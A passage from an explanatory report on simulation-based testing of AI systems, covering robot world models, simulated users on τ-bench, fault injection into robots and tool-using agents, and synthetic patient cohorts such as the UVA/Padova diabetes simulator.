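However, the twin reproduces only what the robot sees. Ahmed and Begum describe it as a visual mirror and leave contact and friction to the real robot. The simulated runs can therefore show that the arm approached a glass from a bad angle, but they are weak evidence of whether the glass would slip. The researchers also limit their assurance to the range of disturbances they simulated, which does not include an object 10 cm out of place.

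Rebuilt scenes can make driving tests more realistic too. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recordings of real drives into scenes that run in CARLA. In one urban scenario, camera-based driving software behaved more as it had in reality with the rebuilt images than with the simulator's own graphics. But as the simulated car leaves the recorded route, the computer has to fill in more of what the cameras did not record. *AETHER* therefore limits how far the view can depart from the recording, based on how well the car's perception still works. It also separates driving errors from errors caused by the simulation, since testers might otherwise blame the software for reacting to flaws in the images.

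### Predicting the next page of text

A learned world model is trained on examples to predict the next state, without hand-written rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text-based ones. Given the current state and an action, such a model predicts the resulting web page, program output or user reply. Some models write out the whole new state, while others predict only what has changed, which saves a lot of work when a click alters one button on a long web page.

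The survey cites an accuracy of about 99% for language models predicting single steps in structured text games. If errors were independent and never corrected, a run of 50 steps would have only a 61% chance of being error-free, and a run of 100 steps a 37% chance. Many errors would be harmless, but some would spoil the rest of the run. For example, if the model later treats a file the agent deleted as still present, the agent may go on to read it, and the tester will miss the damage.

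A language model can instead write a program that simulates the environment. The program keeps track of the files, and the same action in the same state gives the same result unless the program includes randomness. But if the language model gets a rule wrong, the program will apply the wrong rule in every run. The simulated tools that Williams and colleagues built for replaying coding tasks combine the two approaches. They run many commands on a real copy of the code and have a language model make up the results of the others.

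### Testing robots inside generated video

For robots, a world model can generate video. It uses the current camera images and the robot's planned movement to produce the images that should follow, which the robot's control software uses to choose its next movement. Video models can imitate cloth and liquids, which are difficult to simulate with equations, but they can also generate a convincing video of something that would not have happened.

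In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared generated video with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of the robots' control software on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. People watched each eight-second simulated run and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulation ranked the eight versions accurately, but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

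The researchers also tested changed surroundings. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the first image, then set up the same scenes in reality. For the best version of the software, predicted and real success rates across the different kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86. The simulation correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would lower the success rate most. The videos also suggested a reason, since they showed the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

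Other studies report similar or higher correlations:

- Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, compared 18 versions of robot control software, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs of each, and found a correlation of 0.88.
- *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three versions on four tasks.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six versions, each tested in the same 90 sessions.

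The last result comes from an easier test. The video model received the first image and the whole sequence of the robot's actions, so the robot was not reacting to the generated video. Actions from a real session can reveal how the session ended, because a robot that reaches for the same object twice probably missed it the first time.

A high correlation is also weak evidence that the predicted failure rates are right. Suppose three robots succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real attempts, and the simulation predicts 60%, 50% and 40%. The correlation is 1, but the best robot's predicted failure rate is 40% when it should be 10%. Researchers often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each robot, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that robot and any other that the simulation ranked in the wrong order, then averages these differences across robots.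 In this example it is 0, the best possible score, because the simulation ranked all three robots correctly. Both measures suit a developer who wants to pick the best version, but a risk assessor needs the average error in the predicted rates.

The errors go in both directions, so a tester cannot apply a standard correction. DeepMind's simulation underestimated real performance, while both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. The paper's comparison used only five real runs for each combination of task and software, so a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

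Optimistic errors often come from the training data. Most video models for robots learn from demonstrations in which a person successfully guides the robot through a task, so their training data contain few failures. Yin and colleagues found that the most common error of models trained this way was "hallucinated success", in which the video shows the robot completing a task that it failed in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect, using a physics simulator in place of a real robot. The line that best fitted the existing models' predictions implied that a robot that succeeds in 10% of attempts would appear to succeed in 18%. After extra training, the new model's line gave about 9%. However, its predictions for individual tasks were still off by an average of seven percentage points, which is far too much for assessing a robot that fails once in 100 attempts.

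Yin and colleagues addressed this by letting a robot play. One AI model suggested tasks based on what was on the table, and another tried to carry them out. The robot collected data without supervision for up to eight hours at a time, knocking things over and missing its grasp as it did so. A model trained on six hours of this play predicted successful runs about as well as one trained on six hours of demonstrations, but was clearly better at predicting missed grasps and collisions.

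A video model can still reveal dangers when it cannot estimate how often they occur. Choromanski and colleagues used one to generate hazardous scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it did so while a pair of scissors was lying on it. Based on these videos, the researchers set up the same two scenes with real props and confirmed the dangers when the real robot did the same things.

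### Language models as users

A simulated user is harder to check than a robot's simulated surroundings, because a conversation has no laws of motion and many different replies are realistic. The most thorough comparison of simulated and real users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop and an airline while a language model plays the customer. The researchers had 451 real people play the customer in 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 language models playing the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

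They gave each simulator a score out of 100 for its likeness to people. The score is an average of six parts. Four concern behaviour: how customers write, how they give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the last compares the customers' ratings of the agent. For each kind of behaviour, the researchers calculated

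similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the simulator does something and H is how often people do. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which gives a similarity of only 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so even a perfect simulator could not be expected to reach 100. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models.

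The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, where a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators politely tried another approach. Most general-purpose simulators therefore made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

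A simulator can behave unlike people and still give roughly the right success rates. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for how it wrote, but when the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, its success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The average difference was 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which seemed more human overall, and 8.1 points between groups of people. A risk assessor should therefore look at the parts of the score separately and give most weight to the outcomes.

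Simulated users were also poor judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check of whether the agent made exactly the right changes to a database also often differed from people's judgments. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check successful, and a third of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The measured failure rate therefore depends on both the simulated user and the safety oracle, which is the rule or judge that classifies each run.

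### Whose behaviour does the simulator copy?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

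They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts with the American participants. This figure is not comparable with the 67–76% above, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level of difficulty. They had set those levels by running each task five times with a simulated customer, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50% by design. The overall gap was therefore only about five points, but the errors at individual levels of difficulty were larger and went in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

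Part of this pattern could be chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task among the "impossible" ones. The differences between groups of people are more convincing, since everyone's tasks came from the same 18. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

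The simulated customer's results also differed from those of African American Vernacular English speakers by an average of 20.3 points at each level of difficulty, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. Testers who use a single simulated user can't tell whether an agent serves one group worse than another. In the notation used for risk, x has to include who the user is, and testers need a separate h(x) for each group.

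Conversations with people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and found that the agent alone was at fault in 49% of those with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the customer had more often misunderstood or left something out. Such mistakes are part of the risk that a safety assessment examines, since a health chatbot, for example, has to cope with a mother who forgets to mention a fever.

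Better instructions may help, but the results are mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings and tried them on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates grew. Mittal and colleagues told their simulated users to argue with the health chatbots. These users may likewise have been unrealistic in other ways, even if their stubbornness was realistic.

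Both studies paid most of their human participants to act out a task. A customer seeking their own refund may be more impatient or more careful, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger or smaller than the gap these studies measured.

### Twins of individual people

If one simulated user cannot represent everybody, a tester could try simulating many particular people. Companies already sell "digital twins" of individuals for market research. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, *Science News*, September 2026) describes a large test in which such twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

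In the underlying study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created digital twins of people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain news article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

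| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% was only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. The hundreds of extra answers did not produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the 14 basic facts. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give high answers have twins that do too, but it remained weak. Averages over the whole group were not much better. The researchers calculated that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people.

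The twins' answers also varied less than people's, which matters when estimating how often rare failures occur. Suppose that users' stubbornness follows a bell curve, and that a chatbot gives way only to users more than three standard deviations above the average, about 1 in 740. If the simulated users have the right average but only 80% of the real spread, about 1 in 11,000 will be that stubborn, and the simulation will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 15. Peng and colleagues also found other distortions, including stereotyping and overly rational answers, and a twin that is too rational will represent a frightened patient poorly.

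This study looked at survey answers, and twins might do better or worse in a conversation. But it suggests that adding personal details to a simulated user's instructions will not by itself produce a realistic population. Simulated patients have the same problem, with medical records in place of survey answers.

### The case for simulated users

Zhou and colleagues still value simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. A developer can run the same 165 conversations after every change to an agent, which would be impractical with 451 people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents widely with simulators first, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents' ranking changes in the tests with people, the developer knows not to rely on the simulated ranking. Seshadri and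 colleagues recommend using several simulators and checking the results against a varied group of people.

Simulated users can also stand in for people in real danger during safety tests. Testers can check them against records of past emergencies or against actors with medical training. Simulated users are usually too cooperative, so an agent that often fails with them will probably not do better with the public, but success with them is much weaker evidence of safety.

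## What do deliberately injected failures reveal?

An AI system has few chances to fail in a simulated world where every tool works and every object stays in place. In real use, tools time out, cameras get blocked and databases return old records. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many such breakdowns are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. With fault injection, testers cause them deliberately and record how the system responds.

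### The parts of an injection test

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies software that lets language-model agents change records in another system, for example by adding an alert. If the other system adds the alert but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will add the alert twice. Always assuming success will eventually cause a mistake too, because some alerts are never added.

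A test of this kind starts with a fault model, a list of the breakdowns to cause. Xu's has ten, including crashes, invalid permissions, and lost or late confirmations. The tester also has to choose where each fault enters. A lost confirmation enters after the other system has acted but before the agent receives the confirmation. If the software crashed before that action, the alert would not exist and trying again would be the right response.

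The tester then has to check that the fault took effect, because a fault that never happened looks just like one the system survived. Xu's first round of tests did not directly show whether each confirmation had been lost or delayed, so Xu ran another round that recorded this.

The safety oracle that judges each run should check what actually happened rather than rely on the tested system's own record. Xu's oracle used records from the system receiving the actions, since a lost confirmation can make the agent software's log wrong. When confirmations were lost or late, a simple version of the software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A version with several safeguards, including an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, never repeated it. Xu had recorded the language models' requests in advance, so the trials show how well the software around a model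 copes with these failures, but not how the model would react to them.

Finally, the tester needs a record to be able to repeat the test. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) saves every tool's reply during a normal run, then runs the agent again with one reply altered. The agent gets the saved replies as long as it makes the same calls, and live replies once its calls differ. A developer can then test a fix by repeating exactly the same fault. The five agents tested passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

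### EAST's eight faults

Tian and colleagues based the fault model for EAST, their robot-testing system, on published evidence. They collected 107 reports from 15 papers and kept the 81 that described either harm or a dangerous condition that a tester could observe. They then wrote eight faults that a simulator can produce, and first ran each one 200 times:

| Fault | Where it enters | Runs that broke a safety rule, out of 200 |
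|---|---|---|
| Hide the target object from the camera | Perception | 85 |
| Delete the target from the instruction | Instructions | 67 |
| Swap two objects or arms in the instruction | Instructions | 67 |
| Move or turn an object | Environment | 68 |
| Change an object's friction | Environment | 68 |
| Override a gripper command | Actions | 76 |
| Delay one arm's movements | Timing | 68 |
| Mistime the release when one arm hands over to the other | Timing | 200 |

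The six tasks were handing over a block, hammering a block, putting a container on a plate, placing a burger and fries, opening a microwave and adjusting a bottle. Two policies, ACT and RDT, controlled the simulated robot. Both use camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and RDT also takes a written instruction.

Five of the faults apply to both policies in all six tasks, which gives 60 combinations. The two instruction faults apply only to RDT, which adds 12, and the handover fault applies to both policies in one task, which adds 2. The total is 74.

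After each run, EAST looks for evidence that the fault took effect, such as the altered image or the time the gripper opened. If there is none, the test is invalid and counts neither for nor against the robot. EAST also checks whether the robot encountered the intended danger, since a robot that stops before the handover never faces a mistimed one. It then checks whether the robot followed the safety rules and, separately, whether it completed the task.

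All 1,600 faults in this first experiment took effect. The robot broke a safety rule in 699 runs, met the danger and handled it safely in 531, and failed at the task without breaking a safety rule in 370.

Five of the eight faults each led to a violation in 67 or 68 of 200 runs, although these faults have little in common. This suggests that many of the violations came from something the runs shared, such as the difficulty of the tasks. Fault-free runs would normally show whether this is right, and Tian and colleagues report no violations in 600 of them. But they count a safety failure only if the robot met the danger that the fault was meant to create. Fault-free runs contain no such danger, so the zero may simply follow from the definition.

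### A completed task with a broken rule

In one run, EAST changed the instruction to RDT from "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container", and the record confirms that RDT received the altered version. At position 1 in the log, the oracle recorded an incorrect placement, meaning that the robot had released the container with its centre more than 5 cm from the plate's horizontally, or more than 3 cm out vertically. The robot carried on, and at position 121 the simulator reported the task complete. EAST recorded both a completed task and a safety failure, but a tester who checked only the final state would have passed the run. EAST got the same result when it repeated the run exactly and when it repeated it ten times with different random choices by the policy.

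The run is weaker evidence of danger than it first appears. The robot completed the original task although the instruction now asked for the opposite, so it may have largely ignored the change. The violation also came so early that an open gripper may have triggered the rule before the robot had really tried to place anything. A run with the original instruction and the same starting scene would show whether the swap caused the violation. A misplaced container also matters more if it is full of hot soup than if it is empty.

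### Where simpler strategies did as well

In the main comparison, Tian and colleagues gave each strategy 600 tests across five repeated campaigns. Random-Legal picks tests at random from those that suit the task and have permitted settings. Rule-Based always takes the first suitable fault, with a typical setting.

| Result | EAST | Random-Legal | Rule-Based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
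| Valid tests in which the robot met the danger | 76.1% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Valid tests in which it broke a safety rule | 35.3% | 36.1% | 41.3% |
| Completed tasks with a broken rule | 82 | 93 | 106 |
| Distinct patterns of safety failure | 27 | 39 | 8 |
| Combinations tried in each campaign, out of 74 | 74 | 59–63 | 12 |
| Combinations with a valid test in each campaign | 63 | 53–59 | 12 |

EAST's clear advantage is coverage, which suits a tester who has to show that every fault was tried in every task. Random-Legal produced more valid tests, more violations and more distinct patterns of failure, so it would be the better choice for finding as many different problems as possible. No campaign produced a valid test for 11 of the combinations of fault and task, so how the robot would cope with those is unknown.

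Checking tests before running them is still worthwhile. In a separate experiment, 86% of EAST's tests were valid, compared with 69% of tests that the researchers chose at random and did not check.

EAST also fixes its whole list of tests before the first run. This makes the comparison fair, but EAST cannot follow up a near miss with further tests, as the surrogate-guided testing of Gong and colleagues can.

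Tian and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their oracle can apply only rules the simulator can check, which excludes long-term effects, physical quantities the simulator does not model, and judgments about what is acceptable. Errors in the simulator or injection software could be mistaken for effects of an injected fault. The study covers six tasks, two policies and one simulated robot. A real robot's sensors, contact forces and timing may differ from those in the simulation. The team plans to compare the results with physical robots.

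### Loud and quiet tool failures

Most faults injected into language-model agents enter through their tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. A fifth of the 1,920 runs had no planned fault. Each of the others had one: a tool would time out, disappear, reject a call because a parameter had been renamed, or return a believable but wrong value. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

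The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool gave an error message, but in only 58.8% of runs where it gave a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the tool call succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. For the one pair of models tested, telling the agent to check every result made no difference.

Kraishan then measured recovery by whether a run left the files, bookings and other data in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs did. The other 40% or so can't all be counted as failures to recover, because two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

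Wrong values barely affected recovery on this measure, but the measure misses cases in which the agent passes the wrong value on to the user. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which used different tasks, reports that recovery was 37% lower after silent failures than after explicit errors. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), when a broken tool returned an empty reply, agents reported 56.6% of the time that there was no data. A health chatbot that did this when looking up a patient's allergies could tell a doctor that the patient has none.

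In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why agents rely on false information. In one test, an agent tried to change an airline reservation, and the tool reported success without making the change. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the report, and in 17 it had seen it before. A developer could help in the first two groups by making the agent check sooner, but in the third the agent already had the evidence.

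The same fault affected models very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked the reservation and relied on the report in all 30. In a matched test of four models, removing an interface cue to reread the reservation raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 of 115 to all 115.

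He and colleagues also tested automated oracles against human reviewers. One language-model judge, which had a description of the fault, wrongly flagged the agent as relying on that fault in 16 of the 20 runs where the agent had not done so. On fault-free runs, it made this mistake in 5 of 32. Testers should therefore check an oracle on runs in which the system coped with a fault, because an oracle that treats the presence of a fault as harm will exaggerate the risk.

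### From failures to risk

All these failure rates are conditional on a particular fault having happened to a particular system, in the tasks the researchers chose. He and colleagues, for example, injected faults only into tasks the model had already solved without a fault, and they caution that their rates are not estimates for agents in general.

A search tool can return different kinds of wrong answer, and models repeat some far more often than others. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with altered search results. The models repeated a plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, but an unrelated one, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, 12.6% of the time. A tester can get almost any average between these rates by changing the proportion of plausible to unrelated answers.

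To turn conditional rates into a risk, the tester has to weight each by how often the fault occurs:

P(harm) = Σ_f P(f) · P(harm | f)

Here f covers every condition a run can be in, including no fault, and each run counts under exactly one condition. This is the earlier risk formula without the severity weights, with faults as the types of situation. It is also a simple relative of importance sampling, which the section on risk estimates explains.

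Suppose a fault is estimated to occur once in 10,000 runs and leads to harm in 20% of the runs where it occurs. Its estimated contribution to the risk is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 harmful runs in 100,000. If the fault actually occurs once in 1,000 runs, it contributes 20 harmful runs in 100,000, so a tenfold error in the fault's frequency produces a tenfold error in its contribution to the risk.

More injected runs cannot correct that error. A thousand of them would estimate the 20% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, but would not show how often the fault occurs in real use. That frequency has to come from operating records, and a log of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no example of this fault.

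The tester also has to count faults and harm over the same unit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets its fault rate per tool-use step. At a rate of 10% per step, about 65% of ten-step runs would have at least one fault. Someone who read the 10% as a per-run rate would greatly underestimate the risk.

To find how much harm a fault adds, testers have to subtract the harm that occurs without it. In Kraishan's study, 40.4% of runs with a timeout failed to match the fault-free run, but so did 36.7% of runs with no fault, so timeouts raised the mismatch rate by at most about four percentage points.

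Past fault rates are a poor guide when someone causes the faults deliberately. Baiardi, Ruggieri and Sammartino (*A Security Twin to Defeat Intrusions in Cyber Physical Systems*, 2025) point out that attackers change their methods and that new software weaknesses keep appearing. They simulate the attacker as well as the system, and try a range of values for what they cannot measure. A tester without good data on fault rates can do the same and report a range of risks.

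Comparing two versions of a system is easier, as long as the fault is equally common with both. A safeguard that halves the harm after a fault also halves that fault's contribution to the risk, however often the fault occurs.

### Faults that nobody listed

EAST tried all 74 combinations of the eight faults on its list, but the list leaves out others, such as a person reaching into the robot's workspace. A sum over the listed faults counts the contribution of any omitted fault as zero, so it will be too low even if every number in it is correct.

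Running more simulations does not solve this problem either. Baiardi and colleagues note that more runs lower the chance of missing a possible intrusion. But their simulated attacker can use only the weaknesses recorded in the twin, so no number of runs would reveal a weakness that nobody has discovered.

Real use can reveal faults missing from the list. Deployment replay includes unexpected situations if they are common enough to appear in the sampled conversations. Incident reports can also show how much the list misses. If 10 of 40 real incidents had causes not on the list, the listed faults account for only about three quarters of incidents so far.

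### Faults that occur together

Each EAST test contains one fault. Testing pairs of faults would add as many as 28 tests for each policy and task, and many more with different settings and timings. *When Messages Go Wrong* mentions an older tool, FATE, that explores combinations of faults in ordinary software.

Two faults can do far more harm together if one disables the remedy for the other. An agent that loses a confirmation can look up whether its action went through, unless the lookup has failed too. When Xu turned off this kind of lookup, the software could not determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that came just after an action.

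Suppose lost confirmations and failed lookups each affect one run in 10,000, and a single network outage can cause both. If half of all lost confirmations come with a failed lookup, the two faults occur together once in 20,000 runs. If they were independent, they would coincide only once in 100 million runs, and a tester could reasonably ignore the combination. If 80% of the runs with both faults end in harm, they account for 4 harmful runs per 100,000. Lost confirmations alone, at 20% harm, add 1 more. The total is 5 per 100,000, whereas a tester who treated every lost confirmation as a single fault would estimate 2.

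Yang and colleagues corrupted two tools at once in tasks where six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Average accuracy fell from about 98% to between 20% and 26%, depending on the pair of tools. To find out whether the two faults make each other worse, a tester would also need results for the same tasks with only one tool corrupted. Pairs that share a possible cause of failure, such as two tools on the same network, are the best to test first because they are the most likely to fail together in real use.

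## What can synthetic patients show about medical AI?

Testing medical AI often requires simulated patients whose condition changes with treatment. A synthetic patient cohort is a set of simulated patients built to vary as a real patient population does. It can be far larger than the group in a clinical trial, and a tester can repeat a simulated trial exactly at no extra cost. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* (Simalatsar, 2023) lists these advantages and notes that real trials of a medical device typically take two or three years and cost 10 to 20 million euros.

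### Equations, records and role-play

Some synthetic patients consist of equations for part of the body, such as the way insulin lowers blood sugar. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how builders turn one set of equations into many patients. They keep some numbers in the equations the same for everyone and draw the others at random from the distributions found in a population. In a hybrid patient, some of these varying numbers come from a real person, such as the shape of the heart from a scan. In a patient-specific model, they all do. People often call a patient-specific model a digital twin, but a true twin also needs a continuing supply of data. Balmus and colleagues know of no simulated trial that has used one.

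Generated health records are lists of facts such as age, diagnoses, drugs and test results. A statistical model learns from real records which facts tend to occur together, then produces new records that describe no real person. This helps where privacy rules prevent researchers from using real records. Researchers can use a generated record to test whether an AI system reads a patient's chart correctly, but the record cannot change in response to what the system does.

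A language model can also play a patient, using a description of the patient's illness and history. It can respond to anything a chatbot writes, but it has no body that a treatment could change. As with simulated customers, its responses may differ from those of real people.

### What a cohort has to match

Like a set of simulated users, a cohort of synthetic patients needs the right amount of variation as well as the right averages. It also has to combine traits as they occur together in real people.

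Suppose that 10% of people are unusually sensitive to insulin and 10% take large doses, but nobody is in both groups, because sensitive people learn to take less. If the builder of a virtual population draws sensitivity and dose independently, about 3 in 300 virtual patients will have both, and an insulin pump will seem to endanger a kind of patient who does not exist in reality. The same mistake can also hide a danger. If people with kidney disease often take a drug that the kidneys have to clear, independent draws will make that combination too rare.

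Rare cases are the hardest to match. A cohort of 300 has a 26% chance of including anyone with a trait found in one person in 1,000. The builder can add such people deliberately, but needs to know how their bodies work differently.

### A body made of equations

The UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padova, is a widely used physiological cohort. Developers use it to test the artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies cannot make insulin. Kovatchev (2012), who helped develop the simulator, describes it in *Diabetes Technology*.

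The test follows the loop described earlier. The state, s, is the condition of the patient's body. A simulated sensor under the skin produces the observation, o, a glucose reading that usually lags behind the blood by 4 to 10 minutes. The controller, π, which is the real software under test, sets an insulin dose, a. A simulated pump delivers the dose, and the equations calculate the patient's next state. Injected insulin takes time to reach the blood, so the controller must cut the dose before glucose falls too far.

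The Minimal Model, published in 1979, is much simpler than the simulator but shows how such equations work:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X) · G + p₁ · G₀

dX/dt = −p₂ · X + p₃ · (I − I₀)

Here G is glucose in the blood, I is insulin, and G₀ and I₀ are their resting levels. X is the effect of insulin on glucose, which builds up and fades gradually. The ratio p₃/p₂ is the patient's insulin sensitivity. If it doubles, the same extra insulin eventually has twice the effect. The simulator adds equations for digesting meals and absorbing insulin through the skin, but as in this simpler model, its patients differ from one another in their parameters.

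The cohort has 300 of these virtual patients: 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. Simulating one day for one patient takes less than two seconds, so a single computer can simulate a day for all 300 in ten minutes.

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. Three months later, human trials began in the United States, France and Italy with a controller designed entirely in simulation. Kovatchev stresses that success in the simulator does not guarantee success in people, and that the simulator is for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a similar simulator at Cambridge, which lets testers study events that would be rare or dangerous in a trial, such as lost sensor data or a meal that the user forgot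 to enter.

To compare controllers, testers need to weigh high glucose against low. Kovatchev gives a formula for the risk of each reading:

r(G) = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

with G in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk is zero at 112.5 and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, the usual limits of the target range. It reaches about 22 at 50 and again at 250, so a fall of 20 below the range counts as much as a rise of 70 above it. These scores are not probabilities, but researchers have checked them against real events. In several studies, an index built from the low side of the scale typically explained 40–55% of the variation in people's significant episodes of low glucose over the next three to six months.

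### What the early versions left out

The simulator's early patients responded to insulin in the same way all day. Real people's response varies, so a dose that suits dinner may be too small at breakfast. Testing a controller only on the early patients would not have shown whether it could handle this variation. According to *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, adding the variation extended the simulator's valid use from a single meal to a day with several meals.

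*In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* describes how this works in the 2017 population. Each patient has a usual insulin sensitivity for breakfast, lunch and dinner, and a smooth curve joins the three. Every day, the simulator multiplies each value by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 95% of the values fall within 40% of the usual one. The simulator also includes the early-morning rise in glucose. In a harder test, the researchers shifted each patient's sensitivity by up to 30%, so the controller started with the wrong settings.

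Some studies don't use the newer patients. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version with 33 patients whose sensitivity did not vary through the day, and acknowledges that this can limit the conclusions drawn from tests with several meals. A tester who reads that a controller passed "the FDA-approved simulator" should therefore ask which version was used.

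Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, note that the 2017 version still treats exercise rigidly and has limited handling of fat and protein in meals. Virtual patients can also follow instructions more closely than real patients would. In a simulated comparison of two insulins, *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, every patient strictly followed the dosing rule and meal schedule, and nobody snacked at night. The researchers warn that small differences seen under these conditions may disappear in a real trial.

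The evidence that the simulator matches real patients is good but limited. *Personalized blood glucose prediction* cites work showing that the virtual population reproduced the differences in glucose between people in a clinical trial. A virtual population could reproduce those differences and still respond wrongly to a new controller. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) pointed out that nobody had fully tested whether such predictions hold for patients other than those who supplied the data.

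Kovatchev reports that most of the human hospital studies that followed, from 2008 to 2011, found that automatic control kept patients in the target range for longer, with fewer episodes of low glucose, than ordinary pump treatment. These results also support using a simulator to choose designs worth trying, but they don't show how close the predicted number of low-glucose episodes came to the real one.

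### When good records pick the worse model

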